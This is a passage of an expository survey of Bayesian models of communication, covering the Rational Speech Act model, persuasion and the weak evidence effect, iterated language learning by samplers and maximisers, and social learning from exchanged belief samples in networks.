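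- The *literal listener* takes the words at face value, rules out the states in which $u$ is false, and keeps the prior odds among the rest. Call the resulting belief $L_0(s\mid u)$.
- The *speaker* knows the state and makes a softmax choice. An utterance is useful if it would lead a literal listener to the truth, and it may also have a cost $C(u)$, for example because it is long:

$$S_1(u\mid s)\propto e^{\lambda\left(\log L_0(s\mid u)-C(u)\right)}$$

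- The *pragmatic listener* applies Bayes' rule to the speaker's behaviour: $L_1(s\mid u)\propto P(s)\,S_1(u\mid s)$.

Suppose Bob asks Ann whether her friends liked the Italian restaurant. Either all of them did, or some but not all did, and Bob thinks the two equally likely. Ann knows which is true, and can say "some" or "all" equally easily. "Some" is literally true in both cases, since if all of them liked it, some of them did.

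A literal listener who hears "some" still gives probability 1/2 to all the friends having liked the restaurant, while one who hears "all" gives it probability 1. If all of them did like it, Ann, with $\lambda=1$, is therefore twice as likely to say "all" as "some", and says "some" one time in three. If only some of them liked it, "some" is the only true thing she can say. When Bob hears "some", the odds in favour of "some but not all" are therefore 1 to 1/3, or 3 to 1.

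| | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Ann says "some" when all of them liked it | 1/3 | 1/17 |
| Bob's belief in "some but not all" after hearing "some" | 3/4 | 17/18 |

Bob would draw part of this inference even if Ann weren't trying to be informative. If she chose at random between the true sentences, "some" would still raise his belief to 2/3, because she would have to say it in one case and say it only half the time in the other. The rest of the increase comes from her preference for the more informative sentence.

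Bob's conclusion also depends on his prior. If he initially thought there was a 90% chance that everyone liked the restaurant, then at $\lambda=1$ his belief in "some but not all" would rise from 0.10 to only 0.25, and he would still think it more likely that everyone liked it. Scontras and colleagues regard it as a strength of the model that a listener can become more confident in an implied meaning and still think it is probably false.

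The model quantifies an idea from the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that listeners work out what a speaker means by assuming that she follows rules of conversation. The speaker's probability of choosing a sentence depends on whether it is true, how many possibilities it rules out and how little effort it takes, which correspond to three of Grice's rules. The model also applies to a speaker who isn't sure of the state. She chooses the sentence that brings the listener's beliefs closest to her own.

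Frank and Goodman applied the model to a game in which the listener sees a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the speaker says "blue". At $\lambda=1$, the pragmatic listener believes with probability 0.6 that she means the blue square, since she could have picked out the circle by saying "circle". Scontras and colleagues, who build models of this family, write that the models' predictions "consistently prove correct", but experiments with speakers who want to persuade have given more mixed results.

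### Equilibrium or a few steps of reasoning

In the model, Bob and Ann already share a language, and their reasoning starts from its literal meanings. In Lewis's game, either signal could come to mean either state, so the players need some outside reason to settle on one arrangement. Cheap talk is closer to Lewis's game, since swapping the words "low" and "high" would leave an equally good equilibrium.

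They also stop reasoning after a few steps, whereas in an equilibrium each person responds correctly to what the other actually does. Stopping early makes little difference when interests coincide. Suppose Ann realises that Bob is a pragmatic listener and chooses her words for him, Bob allows for that, and so on. At $\lambda=1$, his belief in "some but not all" goes from 3/4 to 5/6 to 7/8, and approaches 1. The extra steps take the pair towards one of Lewis's two perfect arrangements, and the literal meanings determine which one.

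With opposed interests, stopping the reasoning early changes the outcome. If the adviser and the president also start from literal meanings, he expects her to believe his number, so he adds 0.1. She anticipates this and subtracts 0.1, so he adds 0.2, and she subtracts 0.2. After each of her steps, she can recover the exact state except near the top of the scale, where he runs out of room to exaggerate. As the steps continue, more and more of his reports pile up at the top. A president who thinks one step further than her adviser can therefore learn more than the equilibrium allows, and one who thinks one step less will be too trusting. Cai and Wang considered a model of limited reasoning as one explanation for their overly truthful speakers and trusting listeners.

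In *Misunderstandings*, the economist Georg Weizsäcker (2023) tries to bring the two fields together. He argues that many ideas in pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context, are really about beliefs, which economists are used to studying. In one of his examples, Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank, said in 2012 that the bank would do whatever it took to save the euro. Listeners understood that it would buy government bonds on a large scale if necessary, although Draghi did not mention bonds. Weizsäcker mostly considers only two layers of strategic thinking, partly because beliefs about beliefs about beliefs are hard to measure. The evidence he has collected is thin, but it suggests that people often fail to take into account something they know.

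### When the speaker has a case to make

The Rational Speech Act model can also describe a speaker who wants to persuade. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, give the speaker a second source of utility. She still wants the listener to believe the truth, but she also values moving the listener towards a conclusion $w^*$ that may be false:

$$U(u)=\log L_0(w\mid u)+\beta\,\log L_0(w^*\mid u)$$

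Here $w$ is the true state and $\beta$ measures how much she cares about persuading. At $\beta=0$ this is the ordinary model.

A model of speakers who choose messages for their effect can explain why weak evidence for a claim sometimes makes people believe it less. If a prosecutor calls a single witness with circumstantial evidence, a juror may conclude that the prosecutor had nothing better to present. A buyer who distrusts a product without a label reasons in the same way.

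Barnett and colleagues tested this with a game they call the Stick Contest. A judge has to say whether the average length of five sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, is above or below 5 inches. The sticks are hidden from the judge, but two contestants can see them all, and each must reveal exactly one. One contestant wins if the judge says "longer" and the other if the judge says "shorter". The judge knows these rules, including which answer each contestant wants.

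Suppose the contestant who wants "longer" reveals a 6-inch stick. A judge who takes it at face value expects the other four to average 5 inches, so the overall average should be about 5.2. A judge who assumes it is the longest of the five expects the others to lie between 1 and 6 inches and average about 3.5, so the overall average should be about 4. For this judge, any stick shorter than about 7.7 inches counts against the contestant who revealed it.

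The experiment's 723 participants first saw an example set of sticks and predicted which one each contestant would show. Then they acted as judges. About two thirds of them (485) had predicted that contestants would show their strongest stick. When these people saw weak evidence, their average belief in the contestant's side fell to 34.7, on a scale where 50 is neutral. The other 238 had predicted a weaker stick, and their average after weak evidence was 50.1, so weak evidence backfired only in the first group.

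This is good evidence that listeners' expectations matter, because the rival models in the paper take no account of who chose the evidence and predict no connection between the two tasks. The statistical comparison of the models is less decisive. The best version of the pragmatic model scored 3 points better than the best rival on a measure that penalises complexity, and each score had a standard error of more than 9. Barnett and colleagues also note that they measured people's expectations but did not manipulate them. The people who expected weaker evidence may have differed in other ways, such as being less attentive, though the researchers screened for this.

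The best-fitting version of the model treats these people, a third of the participants, as literal listeners rather than pragmatic ones. Some of them may have reasoned further than the pragmatic listener and considered that a clever speaker might avoid the strongest evidence to seem neutral. A few participants' written explanations suggest this.

### Conventions between partners and in a community

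Unlike Bob and Ann, real speakers and listeners don't always share a vocabulary. Hawkins and colleagues object that the basic model assumes a fixed set of meanings that everyone knows, even though a doctor's everyday terms may mean nothing to a patient. Models that build on Lewis's game explain how a community comes to share a vocabulary. But most give each agent a single language to use with everyone, which doesn't fit how people behave with partners they know.

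Psychologists study this with games in which a speaker describes the same odd figures to the same partner again and again. At first, a speaker might call one figure "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand". After three to six repetitions, "martini" may be enough. These short names are often meaningless to someone who wasn't there at the start.

In a 1992 experiment, Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark replaced the listener with a newcomer after six rounds. Speakers went back to long descriptions, then shortened them again with the new partner. Listeners misunderstood only about 2.3% of the time throughout, so speakers had judged well how much each partner needed to hear. In 2010, Fay and colleagues studied this process in four communities of eight people, who communicated by drawing and each played with the other seven in turn. They started over with the first few new partners, but with later ones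 their opening drawings looked more and more like the ones they had settled on before. Because there were only four communities, this is weak evidence for the gradual change.

Hawkins and colleagues explain both findings with a model in which agents learn at two levels. An agent has beliefs about what each partner means by a word, and separate beliefs about what people in the community generally mean by it. Success with one partner changes the agent's beliefs about that partner a lot but its beliefs about the community only a little, because that partner might be unusual.

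A calculation shows why the change is gradual. Suppose you don't know what share of a community would understand "martini", so you treat every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Before you try the word on anyone, you should estimate a 1/2 chance that a stranger will understand it. If one partner turns out to know the word, you can safely use it with that partner again, but your estimate for a stranger rises only to 2/3. It reaches 4/5 after three such partners and 8/9 after seven.

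In the model, the setting also influences which conventions form. Two partners need words for the differences between figures if those differences matter for the task. Otherwise, a broader word will do. Hawkins and colleagues compare their simulations with new experiments on pairs and larger networks, in which people play repeatedly with known partners.

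## Learners who sample a language from their beliefs

A child learning a first language mostly has to infer it from what older people say, without the quick feedback that partners get when they name odd figures for each other. Those older people once learned the language in the same way, a process called *iterated learning*. No outside fact makes one language correct, so learners can't converge on the truth as diners choosing a restaurant might. Researchers want to know which languages a long line of learners ends up speaking, and whether that depends on the first speaker, how much each learner hears or what the learners expect.

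### A chain of two languages

Griffiths and Kalish put one learner in each generation. Each learner hears the previous learner's utterances, adopts a language, and uses it to speak to the next learner. The learners share a prior and know how often speakers make mistakes.

Suppose there are two languages, A and B, which have different words for everything. The prior for A is 0.6, and each learner hears a single word. Speakers use their own language, but with probability 0.05 (the *noise*) they slip and use the other language's word. By Bayes' rule, a learner who hears an A word believes with probability 0.966 that the speaker's language is A, and a learner who hears a B word believes this with probability 0.073.

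A sampler adopts A with exactly these probabilities. If the speaker's language is A, the next learner adopts A with probability $0.95\times0.966+0.05\times0.073=0.921$. The same calculation for a speaker of B gives 0.118. Together these numbers form the *transition matrix*:

| Speaker's language | Learner adopts A | Learner adopts B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.921 | 0.079 |
| B | 0.118 | 0.882 |

Each learner hears only the previous speaker, so this table is enough to predict the whole chain. If the first speaker's language is B, the chance that a learner speaks A is 0.118 after one generation, 0.21 after two, 0.53 after ten and 0.59 after twenty. It approaches 0.6, which is the prior. At 0.6, a change from A to B ($0.6\times0.079$) is as likely as a change from B to A ($0.4\times0.118$), so the probability stays there.

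### Why samplers return to their prior

Griffiths and Kalish proved that this happens with any number of languages and any level of noise. Suppose the chance that a speaker uses language $j$ is its prior probability, $P(j)$. The speaker produces data $d$ with probability $P(d\mid j)$, and the learner then adopts language $i$ with probability $P(i\mid d)$. Overall, the learner adopts $i$ with probability

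$$\sum_d P(i\mid d)\sum_j P(d\mid j)P(j)=\sum_d P(i\mid d)P(d)=\sum_d P(d\mid i)P(i)=P(i)$$

The first step holds because the inner sum is the overall chance of hearing $d$. The second follows from Bayes' rule, and the third holds because the probabilities of everything a speaker of $i$ might say add up to 1. So if one generation's language follows the prior, the next generation's does too.

A standard theorem about such chains shows that the probabilities approach the prior from any starting point, as long as the chain can move from any language to any other in some number of generations. This condition fails if A and B share no words and speakers make no errors, because every learner then adopts the first speaker's language. Otherwise the first speaker's influence fades, since it enters the chain only once, while the prior affects every learner's choice.

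Statisticians already used the same procedure under the name *Gibbs sampling*. They draw from a complicated joint distribution of two quantities by redrawing each in turn, given the current value of the other. In a chain of samplers, the two quantities are the language and the utterances. Each learner draws a language given some utterances, then draws new utterances given that language. The pairs of utterances $d$ and languages $h$ come to follow the joint distribution $P(d\mid h)P(h)$, in which the languages follow the prior.

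The amount each learner hears doesn't change where the chain ends up, but it does change how long the chain takes to get there. In the two-language example, the distance from the prior halves about every three generations if learners hear one word, every 24 generations if they hear three words from the same speaker, and about every 9,600 generations if they hear ten. The chain moves so slowly with ten words because almost every learner acquires the speaker's language correctly.

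### What maximisers do instead

Learners who always adopt the likelier language produce a very different outcome, as the following table for a prior of 0.6 shows.

| | Noise 0.05 | Noise 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in A after hearing an A word | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Belief in A after hearing a B word | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Long-run chance of A, samplers | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Long-run chance of A, maximisers | 0.5 | 1 |

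When the noise is below 0.4, the prior probability of B, a single word outweighs the prior, so a maximiser always adopts the language of the word it hears. At a noise level of 0.05, for example, learners abandon each language one time in twenty, so the two end up equally common despite the bias towards A. When the noise is above 0.4, A remains more likely even after a B word, so every learner adopts A.

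Real languages overlap, which gives a weak bias more influence over maximisers. Suppose A and B use the same word half of the time, and the noise is 0.05. A shared word doesn't favour either language, so the learner adopts A, which has the higher prior. A learner taught by a speaker of B therefore adopts A more than half of the time, while a learner taught by a speaker of A adopts B only one time in forty. By Griffiths and Kalish's formula, the long-run chance of A is about 0.95. This holds for any prior on A between 0.5 and 0.95, because the prior only breaks ties.

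Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths drew attention to this effect in 2007. Smith and Kirby (2008), in *Natural selection for communication favours the cultural evolution of linguistic structure*, give figures for the same kind of model. Each language expresses three meanings, such as three verbs, each in one of three ways, such as three patterns of endings. Of the 27 possible languages, three are fully regular, expressing all three meanings in the same way. Each learner hears three utterances, and the noise is 0.1.

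If learners have no preference, regular languages appear 11% of the time. A very weak preference for regular languages raises their combined prior only to about 12%, and samplers speak them 12% of the time. Maximisers with the same weak preference speak them 75% of the time, and the figure is still 75% when a much stronger preference raises the combined prior to 30%.

### What the world's languages could reveal

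All human languages share some properties. For example, they are *compositional*, meaning that the parts of an utterance correspond to parts of what it describes. Linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky attribute these universals to strong innate constraints on the languages a child can learn. Researchers who simulated iterated learning suggested that weak, general preferences might be enough, because many generations of learning could amplify them.

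Whether learners sample or maximise therefore matters greatly to this debate. Suppose 95% of the world's languages have some feature. If people are samplers and enough generations have passed, their prior for the feature must be 95%, but if they are maximisers, it could be barely above 50%. Griffiths and Kalish wrote in 2005 that if iterated learning alone shaped languages, every human language should count as a sample from the learners' prior. You could then discover the biases of the human mind by surveying the world's languages. Such a survey still wouldn't show that the biases are innate or specific to language, since a strong prior for compositional languages might come from general habits of thought.

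The result for samplers also challenged a popular explanation of why languages have structure. A child hears only a small part of a language but must be able to say new things, and a compositional language is easier to reconstruct from a few examples. Kirby, Griffiths and Smith (2014), in *Iterated learning and the evolution of language*, call this limited exposure a *bottleneck* and describe structure as a language's adaptation to it. To test this, Griffiths and Kalish simulated learners who choose among four compositional languages and 256 languages that assign words to meanings arbitrarily. They gave each set of languages half of the prior probability. Samplers spoke a compositional language about half of the time whether they heard one, three or ten utterances. Maximisers with a noise of 0.05 always spoke one when they heard one or two utterances, but sometimes adopted an arbitrary language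 when they heard three or more. The bottleneck therefore favoured structure only among the maximisers.

Inferring people's biases from the world's languages is risky even if people are samplers. Convergence took thousands of generations in the example with ten words, and children hear far more than ten. Griffiths and Kalish recognised that languages should change very slowly if the evidence identifies them clearly. Many features of today's languages could then have survived from early ancestral languages and might reveal little about the people who speak them now.

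Smith and Kirby asked whether natural selection would favour samplers or maximisers. They assumed that learners benefit from adopting the same language as their peers. A maximiser is better at matching its peers because it never adopts a less likely language by chance. In a population of samplers with a strong preference for regularity, a maximiser with the same preference matches its peers 1.39 times as often as another sampler would. A sampler among maximisers who prefer regular languages does much worse than the others, so sampling can't spread. If this is how evolution worked, it favoured the learners whose languages reveal least about the strength of their biases. But Ferdinand and Zuidema (2009) point out in *Thomas' theorem meets Bayes' rule* that the model covers only a limited range of languages and priors, and doubt that maximising would win in every case.

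### Learning from more than one teacher

Children hear more than one speaker. Griffiths and Kalish extended their result to very large populations, but each learner still learned from a single, randomly chosen speaker. Under that assumption, the share of people who speak a language converges to that language's prior probability.

Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, changed only this assumption. All his learners are samplers with a prior of 0.6 for A, and each hears three words, with a noise of 0.05. If all three words come from one teacher, the share of people who speak A settles at 0.6, as before. If each word comes from a separately chosen teacher, the share rises to 0.983 if it starts above 0.4465. If it starts lower, it falls to about 0.03, even though every learner's prior favours A.

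This happens because the learners misunderstand mixed evidence. A learner who hears two A words and one B word gives A a probability of 0.966, assuming that one person said all three and that the B word was a slip. That inference is good if there was only one teacher, but if there were three, the B word could easily have come from a B speaker. The learners are therefore misspecified agents, and their mistake favours the majority. If 70% of one generation speaks A, about 76% of the next will, and A's share keeps growing in later generations.

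When learners have several teachers, one language ends up with a larger share the more words they hear. If the languages start with equal shares, A's share ends up at 0.6 when learners hear one word, 0.82 when they hear two and 0.98 when they hear three. Even a prior of 0.51 gives A a share of 0.978 when learners hear three words. In Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths's chains of maximisers, by contrast, weak biases had more influence when learners heard less.

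So samplers can also turn a slight preference into a near-universal language, which makes the difference between the two kinds of learner much less important than it seemed. In Smith's larger model with 27 languages, some languages with a fairly high prior probability even end up rarer than languages with the lowest, partly because they lose speakers to similar languages with an even higher prior.

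Ferdinand and Zuidema found independently that two samplers per generation are enough to move the outcome away from the prior. They concluded that if a group of people in an experiment doesn't converge to its prior, this is not evidence that the people are maximisers.

Burkett and Griffiths (2010) address this problem in *Iterated Learning of Multiple Languages from Multiple Teachers* by letting each agent learn more than one language from its teachers. If agents expect strongly enough that the people around them speak different languages, the prior again influences the outcome as it does in a single chain. Such agents have less reason to dismiss a minority's words as slips. According to the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, a later master's thesis found that the strength of this expectation still mattered under more realistic assumptions. In the same thesis, letting agents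 learn how many languages to expect gave inconclusive results.

The form of what people learn may matter as much as the number of teachers. Dediu (2009), in *Genetic biasing through cultural transmission*, modelled agents who learn how often to use a linguistic feature instead of choosing between two languages. In single chains, maximisers exaggerated the bias, as expected. For a prior with a mean of 0.7 and a variance of 0.02, his fitted equations give a long-run frequency of about 0.70 for samplers and 0.81 for maximisers.

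Dediu then put the agents on a grid of 100 regions. They were born, migrated and died there, and they learned mostly from their mothers but also from neighbours. Samplers and maximisers now behaved alike, and both stayed close to the prior. If everyone had the bias, the long-run frequency in the example would be about 0.70 for either kind of learner. Dediu could not say which of the changes was responsible. He found no sign of the takeover that occurred in Smith's model, perhaps because his own agents could represent mixed usage as a frequency and didn't have to treat part of it as error.

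### Learners with different priors

In the models so far, all learners have the same prior. But people differ in memory, attention and experience, and adults learning a second language bring habits from their first. Reali and Griffiths (2009) note that in early Hawaiian Creole, a speaker's word order depended partly on their native language. Later stages of creoles are usually more regular. If learners' biases drive such changes, you might expect a mixed group to end up at the average of its members' priors.

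Navarro, Perfors and colleagues show in *When extremists win* that a chain of learners with different priors often doesn't settle at the average of their expectations. In their example, each learner estimates how often to follow a grammatical rule, then produces ten sentences for the next learner. Half the learners are open-minded, with a prior equivalent to having heard three sentences, two of which followed the rule, so they expect it to be followed 67% of the time. The other half are stubborn, with a prior equivalent to having heard eleven sentences, only one of which followed the rule, so they expect 9%. The average of the two expectations is 38%, but the chain settles at 27%.

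The stubborn learners have more influence because their priors count for more against new evidence. After ten real sentences, an open-minded learner's prior counts as 3 of the 13 sentences in their estimate, while a stubborn learner's counts as 11 of 21. Weighting the two expectations by these fractions gives an average of 27%.

A small minority can have a large influence in this way. In another simulation, 95% of learners had no preference about the rule, and 5% strongly favoured it. Samplers ended up following the rule almost 80% of the time. The minority gains influence as learners hear more, because the majority adapts almost completely to what it hears and the minority doesn't. The same arithmetic gives about 61% if each learner hears ten sentences and 78% if each hears a hundred. When Navarro and colleagues repeated the simulation with maximisers, nearly everyone adopted the rule.

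Ferdinand and Zuidema had earlier reported that groups of samplers with different priors settled on an unweighted average of what each type would have done alone. The weighted average becomes unweighted if all the priors are equally resistant to evidence, which may explain the difference between the results.

A shared prior isn't always enough either. Navarro and colleagues imagine jurors who vote in turn, each seeing the previous juror's vote. Each juror alone would give the plaintiff a 60% chance of being right. They treat the previous vote as new evidence that is right 90% of the time, although everyone saw the same trial. If they vote by sampling from their beliefs, the chance of a vote for the plaintiff rises to about 67% in a long line of jurors. They count the same evidence twice, so the proof for samplers with a correct model doesn't apply.

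### Languages and the things people talk about

In Griffiths and Kalish's model, learners infer nothing about a language from what its speakers talk about, only from the words they use. Perfors and Navarro (2011), in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*, drop this assumption. Suppose the objects in your surroundings are all either very small or very large. You might expect people to have separate words for the two groups before you hear anyone speak. If $x$ is a set of objects and $Q(x)$ is how often learners encounter it, the long-run probability of language $h$ is then approximately

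$$\sum_x P(h\mid x)\,Q(x)$$

This is the average belief of someone who has seen the objects but heard no words. It equals the prior if seeing the objects gives learners no information about the language. The derivation assumes that each learner sees a representative sample of the objects.

Perfors and Navarro tested the idea with 36 squares that varied in size and in shade, from black to white. The first person in each chain learned a random word for each square, and each later person learned from the previous person's answers. In one condition the squares formed two clusters by size, and in another they formed two clusters by shade. After twenty people, the words mostly divided the squares according to these clusters. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, the final languages scored about 0.70 for the expected division and below 0.1 for the other.

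Each condition had only two chains, and Perfors and Navarro describe the results as somewhat preliminary. Still, the difference was large, and it suggests another reason why a language may reflect more than its speakers' biases. Languages might share a feature because their speakers live in similar surroundings.

### What chains of people can show

Psychologists have passed stories and pictures along chains of people since at least 1932. It is hard to test convergence to a prior this way because nobody knows exactly what people expect of a story. In 2007, Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky used a simpler task for which earlier experiments had already revealed people's biases.

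Each participant saw a horizontal bar and predicted the height of a vertical one. After 50 training trials with the correct answers, they made 50 predictions without feedback, which became the next person's training data. People most easily learn a straight-line relationship in which a longer horizontal bar goes with a taller vertical one. If iterated learning reveals biases, the chains of participants should move towards this rising line whatever the first person learned.

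The researchers ran 32 chains of nine people, 288 participants in all. Eight chains started from a rising line, eight from a falling line, eight from a U-shaped curve and eight from random pairs. Twenty-eight chains ended at a rising line, often within a few generations. Three ended at a falling line, and one hadn't settled by the ninth person. The chains that began with a rising line kept it, so the stronger evidence comes from the other 24, of which 20 reached a rising line too.

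This is good evidence that people's biases can quickly replace the original information, but it doesn't show whether people are samplers or maximisers. Samplers with a prior of about 0.9 for rising lines would produce results like these, and so would maximisers with a much weaker preference. The earlier experiments showed which relationship people prefer, but not the exact probability they give it. Nine generations may also be too few for the mixture of rising and falling lines to settle.

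A better test would change the task while leaving people's priors the same. Ferdinand and Zuidema suggest changing how strongly the data distinguish one hypothesis from another. In a chain with one learner per generation, samplers should still end up at their prior, while the outcome for maximisers should generally change. Varying the number of training trials would also work, although chains with more trials would have to be longer because they converge more slowly.

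Both tests assume that everyone in the chain has roughly the same prior. Navarro and colleagues argue that chains are unreliable for measuring biases when people differ a lot, because a few stubborn participants can determine the result. Experiments that examine each person's choices separately avoid this problem and can test directly whether people match probabilities.

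## Networks in which agents exchange samples of their beliefs

A chain of samplers loses the information its first speaker had. Deshpande and colleagues study the same kind of agent in a network whose members stay and keep communicating. These agents don't maximise anything when they speak, and a single message is weak evidence. In the long run, though, the group can recover all the information about the state in its members' signals, which groups of maximisers often fail to do.

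### The sampling model

The agents share a prior, and each gets one private signal at the start. In every round, each agent draws a value of the state at random from its current posterior and reports it to its neighbours, so a resident might name the Italian restaurant one week and the French one the next. All agents update by Bayes' rule, remember everything they have heard, and know that the messages are random draws from their neighbours' posteriors.

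Suppose the prior is even and tips are right with probability 0.7. As a sampler, Ann names the better restaurant only 58% of the time in the first week, so her message is less informative than her tip. If Bob has a tip for the French restaurant and hears Ann say "Italian", his belief that the Italian restaurant is better rises from 0.30 to 0.37. If Ann were a maximiser and Bob saw her walk into the Italian restaurant, he could infer her tip, and his belief would rise to 0.50.

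Deshpande and colleagues prove two theorems about the long run:

- **Agreement.** If the network is connected, all the agents' posteriors converge to the same limit. The signals may depend on each other in any way.
- **Efficient learning.** If the signals are also independent given the state, this limit is the pooled posterior.

The two-coin case shows why the second theorem needs its extra condition. Each agent says "match" half the time, whichever side it sees, so the draws carry no information.

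### Why the agents agree

The proof of agreement combines the convergence of beliefs with a simple fact about squared errors.

1. Each agent remembers what it has heard and has a correct model of it, so its belief settles down. Call Ann's final belief $p_A$ and Bob's $p_B$.
2. Bob hears Ann name the Italian restaurant with a probability that approaches $p_A$. Over many weeks, the share of her messages that name it approaches $p_A$ too, so Bob learns her final belief from this frequency. She learns his in the same way.
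3. Count the Italian being better as 1 and the French being better as 0, and call this number $S$. A Bayesian's belief has the smallest expected squared error of any estimate it could make from what it knows.
4. Both of them could also calculate the midpoint of their two beliefs. Its squared error is

$$\left(S-\frac{p_A+p_B}{2}\right)^2=\frac{(S-p_A)^2+(S-p_B)^2}{2}-\frac{(p_A-p_B)^2}{4}$$

5. If the two beliefs differed with positive probability, the midpoint would therefore have a smaller expected error than the average of the two, and so a smaller one than the worse of the two. Whoever held the worse belief could have improved on it, which contradicts step 3.

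For example, if the beliefs were 0.6 and 0.8 and the Italian was better, the squared errors would be 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10, while the midpoint's squared error would be 0.09. The argument applies to every pair of neighbours, so everyone in a connected network ends up with the same belief.

### Why they use all the evidence

Agents could agree without having used all the evidence. The argument that independence rules this out concerns all the cases in which the group ends up at a given belief $p$.

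1. Ann has already taken her own tip into account, and she ends at $p$ whichever tip she had. So among these cases, the Italian restaurant is better equally often when her tip favoured it and when it didn't. The same is true of everyone else's tip.
2. Give each signal a score equal to the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. By step 1, no single agent's score is correlated with the state among these cases, so the sum of the scores isn't either.
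3. Because the signals are independent given the state, the sum determines the pooled posterior, and a higher sum makes the Italian more likely to be better. If the sum varied among these cases, it would be correlated with the state.
4. The sum must therefore be the same in all of them. Anyone who knows $p$ can then work out the sum, and $p$ is the pooled posterior.

If Ann and Bob both had tips for the Italian restaurant, they both end up believing with probability 0.845 that its food is better. They still name different restaurants in about 26% of weeks, because each draws separately from this shared belief when choosing which one to name. The theorems concern only how the agents talk, so Ann and Bob could still eat where they think the food is better.

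### What random messages reveal

By the imitation principle, maximisers who watch each other's actions do equally well in the long run, but their choices can still hide much of their evidence. A sampler chooses each option with a probability equal to its belief in that option, so anyone who listens for long enough can distinguish a belief of 0.63 from one of 0.90.

The ten friends have a prior of 0.8 for the Italian restaurant, but their tips all favour the French one. They learn nothing from each other if they are maximisers. When they sample instead, each friend at first names the French restaurant with probability 0.37, compared with 0.10 for someone whose tip favoured the Italian. In the first week, three or four of the ten will typically name the French restaurant, whereas about one would if all the tips had favoured the Italian. As they keep talking, the friends approach the pooled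 posterior and become almost certain that the French restaurant is better.

So randomness helps the group because it makes the probability of each message depend on the speaker's exact belief. Maximisers who could state their beliefs precisely would not need it. Learning this way takes time, since listeners need many messages to infer a belief from frequencies, and both theorems describe only the limit.

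### What the chain of generations lacks

In a chain of generations, the same random draws lead beliefs back to the prior. Each learner hears a fixed amount, makes one draw from its posterior and speaks from that draw alone. The next learner can't ask for more draws or hear the first speaker directly, so the noise in each draw stays in the chain. Draws in the network are just as noisy, but the listener keeps adding them up and the speaker with the original evidence keeps talking. Even in a line of ten agents, each talking only to its neighbours, the evidence from one end would eventually reach the other without loss.

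The agents also have to know how messages arise. Bob must allow for Ann's later draws partly reflecting what he told her earlier and, in a larger network, what she heard from people he never meets. An agent who remembers everything but is wrong about where the messages come from can do much worse than one who forgets.

### When reports pass for fresh evidence

Deshpande and colleagues give an example in which two agents make this mistake. It is easiest to describe with a coin whose chance of landing heads is unknown and initially equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Ann sees one toss land heads, and Bob sees another land tails. Ann's best estimate of the chance of heads is 2/3, Bob's is 1/3, and someone who saw both tosses would estimate 1/2.

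Each week the two agents predict a coin toss, each saying "heads" with probability equal to its current estimate. If they understood where the predictions came from, both would settle on 1/2. Suppose instead that each mistakes the other's prediction for a report of a real toss the other has just seen.

Each person's estimate can now be represented as the share of red balls in an urn, where red stands for heads. Ann's urn starts with two red balls and one black, and Bob's starts with one red and two black. Every week each of them draws a ball from their own urn, puts it back, and adds a ball of the same colour to the other's urn. If both draw red in the first week, which has a probability of 2/9, Ann's estimate rises from 2/3 to 3/4 and Bob's from 1/3 to 1/2, although nobody has tossed the coin again.

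The average of the two estimates has no tendency to rise or fall, because the expected share of red balls added equals the share already there. Early draws move the average a lot and later ones hardly at all, so it settles at a value that depends on chance. Ann and Bob end up with the same estimate because each urn fills up with copies of balls from the other. From this starting point, their shared final estimate has a mean of 1/2 and a standard deviation of about 0.18, so values near 0.3 or 0.7 are not unusual.

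They also become certain of it. After 1,000 weeks, each thinks they have evidence from 1,001 tosses and puts the uncertainty in their estimate at about 0.016 (one standard deviation). The two real tosses justify an uncertainty of about 0.22, however long they talk. Nothing they hear will alert them to the mistake, because if they have settled on 0.7, each hears "heads" about 70% of the time, as they would expect from a coin with that chance of heads.

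Larger groups can go wrong in the same way. *Fluctuation Theorems for Synchronization of Interacting Polya's urns* (2014) considers any number of urns in which the colour of each new ball depends partly on the urn's own contents and partly on the average of all the urns. All the urns approach the same random proportion. Without the influence of the average, each would approach its own random proportion, like the belief of a person who mistakes their own guesses for new evidence. When such people talk to each other, they come to agree, but their shared belief is no closer to the truth.

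*Interacting Urns on a Finite Directed Graph* (2019) also finds that the limits are random when every urn adds copies of the balls drawn, but fixed when some urns never change. If Ann stopped listening and went on saying "heads" two thirds of the time, Bob would become certain of 2/3. One stubborn member thus makes the limit predictable, because everyone else converges to her opinion.

### Learning without modelling the neighbours

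Correct Bayesian updating on a network requires calculations that few people could do. JafariNodeh, Ajorlou and Jadbabaie (2024), in *Belief Samples Are All You Need For Social Learning*, show that agents who exchange samples of their beliefs don't need most of these calculations if they keep receiving new private signals.

Each agent holds two kinds of information separately. It forms a private belief by Bayes' rule from its own signals alone, and it counts how often each neighbour has named each state. Every counter starts at 1, so that no state ever has a frequency of zero. The agent then multiplies these together, with each raised to a power that reflects how far it trusts that source:

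$$\text{belief in }\theta\ \propto\ (\text{private belief in }\theta)^{a}\times\prod_j(\text{frequency with which neighbour } j \text{ names }\theta)^{a_j}$$

The powers add up to 1. Finally, it draws a state from this belief and announces it.

JafariNodeh and colleagues prove that every agent becomes certain of the truth with probability 1 if the network is strongly connected and, for any two states, at least one agent gets signals that can distinguish them. No agent needs to be able to learn the truth alone. Suppose a Greek restaurant opens in the town, and the Italian is still the best. If Ann's tips can rule out only the French restaurant and Bob's can rule out only the Greek, together they can still rule out both.

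The rule works because private evidence builds up exponentially, whereas frequencies change much more slowly. After 100 weeks of tips that are right 70% of the time, an agent's own evidence typically favours the truth by about $e^{34}$ to 1. Even if a neighbour had named the wrong restaurant every time, the counts would favour that restaurant by only 101 to 1. With a power of 0.4 on the private belief and 0.6 on the neighbour's record, the private evidence contributes a factor of about 770,000 towards the truth and the neighbour's record a factor of about 16 against it. An agent who can rule out a state will therefore name it only finitely many times. As the frequency of that state in the agent's record falls towards zero, the agent's neighbours come to doubt the state too, and the doubt spreads through the network.

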